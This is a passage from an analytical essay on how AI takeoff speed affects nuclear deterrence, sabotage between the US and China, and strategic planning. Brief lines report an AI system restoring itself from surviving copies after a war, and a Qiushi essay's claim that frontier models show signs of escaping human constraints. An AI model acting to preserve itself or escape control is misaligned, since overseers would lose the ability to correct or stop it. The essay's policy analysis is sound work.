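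That protection depends on humans making the decision. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that an AI system could restore itself from surviving copies after a war, so it might accept losses that no government would. The author replies that a government indifferent to its own citizens would also be willing to strike with a much smaller advantage.

### The race between attack and countermeasure

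The arguments in the interview depend on defenders having time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear deterrence survived the Cold War partly because new weapons arrived slowly enough for rivals to adapt. If the United States had fielded a modern missile force in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first.

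Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. If the attacker is faster, there is a "window of vulnerability" when the new capability works and the countermeasure isn't ready. He gives an example from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they were noisier than American ones. However, the Navy never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

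A simple calculation can give an estimate of the window. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new detection system needs ten years of research and three years of construction, and that the defender needs five years to develop and field a countermeasure.

| Case | Attacker ready | Countermeasure ready | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at the normal pace | Year 13 | Year 5 | None |
| Research ten times faster | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |
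| Ten times faster, and the defender responds only when construction starts | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| Ten times faster, with new software for existing sensors that takes three months to install | Year 1.25 | Year 5 | 3.75 years |
| Ten times faster, with construction, but AI halves the defender's response time | Year 4 | Year 2.5 | None |

The first two cases show how a fast takeoff could open a window that a slow one would not. Once research takes only a year, the attacker spends most of the time on construction, so speeding up research further changes little. The same limits on factory building that affect drones and ships then also protect the defender.

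Software is more dangerous because it needs little construction and leaves few visible signs. Winter-Levy argues that rivals would notice an effort to fill the oceans with sensors, but might not notice a sudden improvement in how the United States analyses data it already collects. In the table, the defender starts its response on the first day, so a defender that learned of the software late would be exposed for longer than 3.75 years.

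A government with a window of advantage might not be able to use it. The attacker would have to recognise the window, test the system, write a plan and persuade its leaders to act before the countermeasure was ready. If that took two years, a one-year window would be too short. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that AI would also improve decoys and deception, so decisive leads may be short and hard to recognise at the time. Pimpale expects the country with better AI to win such a contest anyway, because it can answer each countermeasure faster than its rival can invent the next.

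Even successful countermeasures could make a nuclear accident more likely. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might automate retaliation or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) call such measures extraordinarily dangerous but think a country that feared AI domination might adopt them.

### A century of undersea research in ten years

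Submarines are a hard case for the defender because each one has to stay hidden for decades after its designers finish work. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, ask what would happen if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. In year *t*, the science would have reached the level otherwise expected in

2030 + 10(*t* − 2030).

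A century of progress in the ten years to 2040 would bring undersea sensing to the level expected in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its sea-based nuclear missiles. Pruet and colleagues write that before the last of them first deploys, the science will be fifty years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires. If that deployment comes around 2040, the implied retirement date is about 2080. At the same rate of progress, undersea sensing would reach its 2080 level in 2035.

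This is a thought experiment that covers only the science, and Pruet and colleagues avoid forecasting dates. A country would still have to build the sensors and deploy them at sea, including in waters where the other side could interfere with them. Research on hiding submarines might speed up by the same factor. But a navy cannot easily rebuild a hull already in service, so the defender would probably have to rely on decoys, escorts and changes in how it operates its submarines.

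Most studies of the subject assume a human pace of research. Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* examines quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and finds that only AI processing of sonar signals offers a real improvement. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes that improvement as "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) points out that the technologies that threaten submarines can also protect them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

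The Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) looked further ahead, over 30 years, and reached the opposite conclusion, that the advantages of missile submarines were likely to disappear.

A tenfold speed-up would bring all these dates much closer. Stefanick's 20 years run to 2045. If research kept its normal pace until 2030 and then became ten times faster, it would make the remaining 15 years of progress by the middle of 2031. It would reach the end of the Australian study's period, 2050, in 2032. Submarines might still stay hidden after those dates, because Stefanick gives a minimum and his judgement depends on physical limits as well as on the pace of research. But a forecaster who expects a takeoff of a year or less cannot assume that a 20-year assurance will last 20 calendar years.

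### Two dates in one forecast

A forecast of when AI will shift the military balance therefore needs separate dates for the conventional shift and the end of nuclear deterrence. In the earlier model, a six-month takeoff, a three-year conversion and an eight-year integration lag put the conventional shift in year 3.5. If a disarming capability took ten years to develop after superintelligence, because it has to be almost perfect, nuclear deterrence would last until year 10.5, seven years after the conventional shift. If countermeasures always kept up, deterrence would last indefinitely.

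Takeoff speed may matter more for when AI could disarm a nuclear power than for when it shifts the conventional balance. In the earlier model, the conventional shift comes in year 8 whether takeoff lasts six years or twenty. If only superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, lengthening takeoff from six years to twenty would move that date from year 16 to year 30, and probably later, because defenders would have more time to prepare. This difference would be smaller if Pimpale is right that AI short of superintelligence could be enough.

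The weaker side could still lose a lot between the two dates. Goldstein and Salib argue that the country that won the race to AGI could win regional and proxy wars while nuclear weapons still protected its rivals' home territory. They doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. If the United States lost the race, it would lose much of its power abroad but could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

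The effect of nuclear deterrence is harder to judge in the case of Taiwan. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win despite having weaker forces. If the United States gained overwhelming conventional superiority, China might still deter it from intervening over Taiwan by being willing to run a higher risk. If China gained that superiority, the United States would have to decide how much risk Taiwan was worth. Either change would alter the likely result of a battle in the strait, but would not determine whether either government was willing to fight.

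The stronger side might also try to gain ground through a series of demands, each too small to provoke a nuclear response. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers this a possible way to disempower a nuclear state without a war, but notes that nobody can reliably predict which demand would trigger retaliation. A leader may accept serious losses and then react violently to a minor insult.

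Forecasters should not assume that the conventional balance will shift before nuclear deterrence does. If the decisive breakthrough were software that found hidden weapons in existing data, a state might threaten its rival's arsenal before it had built many new drones or ships. Winter-Levy's doubts about testing and trust would still apply, so this order seems less likely than the reverse.

The second date also depends on the defender. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not disarm China even if it won the race to AGI, because China has its own AI industry and could improve the protection of its warheads while they still deter an attack. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay predicts that Russia's economy and conventional forces will become obsolete while its warheads still deter an attack, and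 compares this likely outcome to the Soviet collapse, which happened without a military defeat.

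## What states do while the speed is unknown

A government that expected a rival's AI to leave it defenceless would have little reason to wait until the rival built superintelligence. It might attack the rival's data centres, copy its models or negotiate a pause, and any of these would change the length of the takeoff or the size of the rival's lead. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate both how fast takeoff will be and how fast governments expect it to be.

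### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. They think it is the default state of affairs between great powers and want governments to make it more stable.

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of racing claim, Chinese planners who saw an American project succeeding would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action. A stronger argument for racing therefore also gives the rival more reason to attack.

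Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, lists attacks China could carry out, from mildest to most severe. It could hack data centres and training runs, or secretly pay criminals to cut fibre-optic cables and damage grid connections. It could kill leading AI researchers or fire conventional missiles at data centres. At the extreme, it could use nuclear weapons, including one detonated high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States. Delaney thinks Russia might have even more reason to attack, because it cannot compete in AI.

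Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion using game theory. He starts with a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by harming the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, but the outcome of the game is mutual sabotage. "Wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the possibility of striking first make the rivalry less stable. Repeating a game often helps players cooperate, because each can punish the other later, but in Root's model it makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds shared dangers such as losing control of AI. These results follow from the payoffs he chose. They show that the motive for sabotage is plausible, but they don't measure how likely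 either government is to act on it.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney divides the MAIM argument into three premises and estimates the chance of each.

He gives about 70 percent to the first premise, that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. Automated AI research could turn a small American lead into an enormous one, and China would be no better off if the Americans lost control of their system. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese spies could also learn exactly what the United States was building, and Beijing could still fail to predict what the system would do.

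The second premise, given a probability of about 60 percent, is that if China has this fear, it will attack and delay American AI by at least six months. China could not rely on American promises, because nobody could enforce them once the United States had a decisive advantage. Delaney considers whether the United States could build a rule into its AI against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but he thinks it may be reluctant to restrict itself. The main reason for China to hold back is fear of retaliation.

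There is also no obvious moment to attack. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would respond.

The third premise, also about 60 percent likely, is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and a China frightened enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. But the United States might instead move its computing into underground data centres or split training among many sites. It might also think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final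 warnings" and then done little.

The chance that all three hold is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, that chance should be 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6), because the second premise already includes a six-month delay. The 25 percent is the chance that China delays American AI and the United States then backs down. The remaining 17 percent is the most dangerous case, in which China's attacks do serious damage and the United States carries on.

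The result is also sensitive to the inputs. If each premise were ten percentage points more likely, the chance that all three hold would be 39 percent, and if each were ten points less likely, it would be 15 percent.

Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, doubts that threats of attack would be credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that states would have no clear threshold for when to strike, and that a state could escape the threat by racing fast enough. He prefers to rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

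### Too fast to notice, too slow to matter

Delaney accepts that takeoff speed can undermine the threat of a Chinese attack. If takeoff is too fast, China may not notice in time to respond. If it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, so China would have no reason to attack. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond, although a sudden algorithmic breakthrough could still surprise it.

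Suppose China trails by seven months, the average gap between released models since 2023, and needs nine months (an invented figure) to notice the takeoff, decide what to do and prepare an attack.

| Takeoff interval | Share of the interval that the American lead covers | Time left to attack before superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | All of it, with four months to spare | None |
| 18 months | 39% | 9 months |
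| 5 years | 12% | 4 years 3 months |
| 10 years | 6% | 9 years 3 months |

In the three-month case, China has not yet reached human-level AI when the United States reaches superintelligence. In the ten-year case, China has plenty of time to attack but trails by only 6 percent of the way to superintelligence. In the eighteen-month case, it has both a strong motive and enough time to attack.

The limits of this middle range are uncertain. AI research may speed up visibly before AI reaches full human level, so China could start preparing earlier. Laboratories could also hide the speed-up, which would leave China less time. If China were caught by surprise, it might still attack while the United States was building its new weapons, though by then it would face superhuman hackers.

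Delaney's 70 percent therefore averages over different takeoff speeds. A forecaster confident that takeoff will last ten years might give the first premise only 30 percent. The chance that China would attack would probably fall as well. If it fell to 30 percent, the result would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 5 percent, a fifth of Delaney's figure.

### How sabotage would move the date

In the earlier example of a one-year takeoff and a three-year conversion, a 25 percent chance of a six-month delay makes the average date of the shift only about six weeks later.

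If sabotage damaged American data centres and China kept working during the repairs, a seven-month US lead could shrink to about one month. Sabotage can therefore make the first superintelligent weapons much less decisive even if it barely postpones them.

A negotiated slowdown would change the date more. If the attacks led both countries to pause for five years, military integration would finish first, and the balance would shift in year 8 instead of year 4. A forecaster who gave such a pause a 25 percent chance should report both dates with their probabilities.

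### Why a rival might prefer to follow

A state that expects a takeoff of ten years has a cheaper alternative to sabotage, which is to let the leader pay for the expensive experiments and then copy the results. Delaney thinks China may reason this way, especially if it could still steal the leader's model weights deep into an intelligence explosion. It would then never fall far behind, so it would not need to risk a war. It could spend the savings on drones, factories and training, which would decide the balance if military integration finished first.

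The plan could fail because China has fewer advanced chips and might be unable to compete even with identical models. It could also fail if China's estimate of takeoff speed is wrong. If takeoff took one year instead of ten and China were seven months behind, the United States would already be 58 percent of the way to superintelligence when China reached human-level AI. China would then have five months to switch to racing or sabotage.

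Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman write in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was not racing, China would probably start racing overnight. A forecaster should therefore not assume that a rival's present caution will last.

### Do Chinese laboratories expect an intelligence explosion?

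Much of the American debate depends on guesses about Chinese beliefs. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears the argument that the United States cannot slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Many people who make it admit to him that they are not China experts. He adds that for a long time several AI experts insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming.

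Some evidence supported that view in 2025. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) found few Chinese figures who publicly expected an imminent AGI breakthrough, though the AI company DeepSeek was an important exception. China was building fewer AI data centres than the United States, and many of them reportedly stood unused. But Webster also noted that Chinese technologists have reason to keep quiet, because the Communist Party sees AGI as a possible source of political instability. Their silence was therefore weak evidence of what they believed.

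By 2026, Chinese AI researchers and companies were speaking more openly about AI that improves its own successors. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic in this field. In September, thirty-five Chinese researchers described five levels of self-improving AI, according to *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (The Rundown AI, 2026). In November, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026) reported that Tang Jie, co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, had called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and had warned that it would create new risks for human oversight.

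jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of Chinese reactions on LessWrong, adds that Z.ai, under its Chinese name Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". The survey's author has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they may expect AI to speed up their research without expecting the leap that would follow in a takeoff of a year or less.

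Chinese scholars also disagree about what AI can do now. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports Jiang Yuhao's argument that spending on AI has raised productivity mainly among data-centre operators and software developers, and that current models are limited to explicit and repetitive tasks. AI systems now carry out parts of AI research, which casts doubt on his claim about current models, but a Chinese official who agreed with Jiang would see little reason to fear an American breakthrough.

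### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"). In it, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet.

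The passage is one sentence in a long essay about deepfakes, attacks on power grids and the gap between rich and poor countries. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "intelligence burst". Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. Still, Qiushi's website repeated the warning on 27 November, which suggests its editors stood by it.

The essay's recommendations fit a takeoff of many years better than one of months. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control but does not ask anyone to slow down. In the essay, which Qiushi republished on 27 November, Qing Yuan advises countries to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and to build trust before trying harder ones. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion to last six months would be unlikely to start there. Qing Yuan also notes that agreeing a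 single global technical standard often takes years. But official essays have to suit many readers, and the modest programme may reflect what Qing Yuan thought other governments would accept.

Qing Yuan's warning also differs from the fear behind MAIM, because it describes AI that escapes everyone's control rather than an American victory. Delaney counts both as reasons for China to fear American superintelligence. But an uncontrollable Chinese system would be just as dangerous to China, so the fear of losing control also gives Beijing a reason to limit its own projects. This makes a joint slowdown easier to imagine than it would be if China feared only American domination.

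### The Trump–Xi remarks

Three days after the essay appeared, the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. China's short published record of the meeting adds little.

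BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two men also discussed superintelligence without defining it. Either side may now simply mean AI when it uses the word. On 29 September Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Regulators had sixty days to define the new term, and the summit took place nine days before that deadline. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that Beijing's foreign ministry "attaches importance" to the new term.

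The remarks are therefore almost no evidence that Xi expects a takeoff of a year or less. They do show that AI is on the agenda at the highest level, which would help if the two governments had to negotiate a pause quickly. The United States had tightened limits on advanced chip exports just before the meeting, so guardrails have not replaced competition.

The Chinese evidence suggests that laboratories expect AI to improve itself and that some officials worry about losing control of it. There is little sign that the leadership expects to lose its power within months of an American breakthrough. Forecasters should lean towards expecting China to follow and adopt others' advances, while watching for a sudden change.

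### Riding it out

Planners who do not know the speed can prepare for the dangers that several speeds share. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-equipped forces, rather than race for AGI or restrict it. A rival that cannot profit from a surprise attack has less reason to launch one. The strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

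This strategy is strongest against a takeoff of several years or more, because engineers have time to strengthen networks and field countermeasures. It would also reduce the damage from sabotage, so it suits the middle range of takeoff speeds, where MAIM is most likely. It is weakest against a takeoff of a year or less in which the rival leads. Defences built against human-level AI might then fail against superintelligent weapons, and the United States would have given up some of the speed that could have kept it level with its rival. If takeoff is slow, the United States loses little by choosing this strategy, since protected power grids and data centres are useful anyway.

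### Keeping options open

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence* proposes a "Freedom of Action" strategy of spending money now so that the government can choose later. The government would invest in AI safety, build tools to monitor computing power and verify agreements, reform its security institutions and prepare emergency plans (summarised in Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 473*, 2026).

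The RAND paper describes seven strategies that the United States might eventually need. The country could dominate AI, develop it jointly with China, or prepare society through voluntary commitments. It could seek a verified global halt, stop its own development and destroy foreign programmes if necessary, or rely on markets to make AI safe as it improves. If everything else failed, it could build protected settlements where some people might survive and keep control over their own lives.

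Though not one of the five uncertainties on which the paper bases the choice, takeoff speed affects several of them, including how close dangerous AI is, whether anyone could gain a decisive advantage and whether countries can agree to restrain themselves. A takeoff of six months would make a decisive advantage more likely and leave less time to agree on restraint.

The strategy works best when takeoff lasts several years, because governments can then learn the speed before they choose. If the tools to verify a pause took three years to develop and work began only when human-level AI arrived, they would be ready halfway through a six-year takeoff, but two and a half years after the end of a six-month one. In a takeoff of a year or less, the strategy helps only if the government has already done the work. If takeoff is slow, or never happens, the government will have paid for many tools it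 never uses. Clark thinks the United States now spends almost everything on going faster, which he compares to improving a car's engine without buying seatbelts or brakes.

### Planning across eight worlds

In a January 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible worlds, which differ in whether AI advances to superintelligence or levels off, whether breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing. They argue that a government should take the most likely world as its base case and test each policy against it, while guarding against the worst. It should prefer policies that work in several worlds or that it can reverse.

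The base case may not be very likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of superintelligence is 30 percent, the chance that copying is hard is 40 percent, and the chance that China is racing is 70 percent. If the three were independent, the likeliest world would be the one with limited AI, easy copying and a racing China, at

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.294.

A government that planned only for this world would be wrong about 70 percent of the time. The most dangerous world, with superintelligence, AI that is hard to copy and a racing China, would have an 8.4 percent chance, high enough to justify a plan. In practice the answers affect one another, since China's decision to race depends partly on how fast it thinks AI is advancing.

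The recommended policies differ sharply between worlds. In the most dangerous world, Sullivan and Feldman would consider a new Manhattan Project and the tightest export controls the government could enforce. In the most likely world in the example, they suggest that the United States might do better to release safe versions of its models openly, so that other countries adopt them. The government could not take those models back if superintelligence then arrived.

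Sullivan and Feldman's framework leaves out time. A ten-year takeoff might look like one of their worlds without superintelligence for most of the decade, then become one of the worlds with it. Their approach is strongest in that case, because intelligence agencies could track the pace of progress and revise the odds of each world. In a takeoff of a year or less, the revised odds might reach the president after the important decisions were due. Sullivan and Feldman partly address this problem by asking for a plan prepared in advance for each world, but officials would still have to recognise which world they were in.

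### Sprinters, marathoners and skeptics

Webster, of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, advises the government to pick one plan for now and be ready to change it. He divides experts into sprinters, who expect AGI soon and think the winner's advantage may be permanent; marathoners, who expect AI to spread gradually from industry to industry; and skeptics, who think AGI is decades away. The camps disagree mainly about when AGI will arrive, but their plans also suit different takeoff intervals.

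| Camp | What the United States would do | If takeoff lasts a year or less | If takeoff lasts several years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinters | Put everything into reaching AGI first, even if that means cancelling a new fighter or attack submarine | The strongest position in the race, and the most likely to provoke an attack | Hundreds of billions of dollars lost, fewer modern weapons, and a stronger Chinese industry |
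| Marathoners | Spread AI through the economy, control costs and keep the ability to expand | Possibly too little time to expand | The strongest position if adoption decides the balance |
| Skeptics | Buy ships and long-range missiles, and fund AI only where it clearly pays | A large deficit with few ways to recover | Money saved, but a disadvantage against any rival that integrates AI well |

Webster recommends the marathon because the government can speed up or slow down as evidence arrives. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* also treats the competition as a marathon in spreading AI, with no finish line at AGI. In August 2025, Webster judged that AGI was unlikely in the near term. That judgement needs regular review now that AI agents do a growing share of AI research, because a government that expands late would be at a disadvantage if takeoff lasted a year or less.

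Preparing for a slow takeoff is less risky for the United States than it looks, because American companies are already racing to develop AI. Private AI investment in the country was $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times what the federal government spent on AI research and development in fiscal year 2025. The government can leave that race to the companies and concentrate on adoption, although it then has less control over how carefully they develop AI.

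Rivals also react to the plans they see. If Washington cancelled a submarine programme to pay for data centres, Chinese analysts would probably conclude that it expected takeoff to take months. Beijing might then race harder or prepare an attack, even if the American estimate was wrong.
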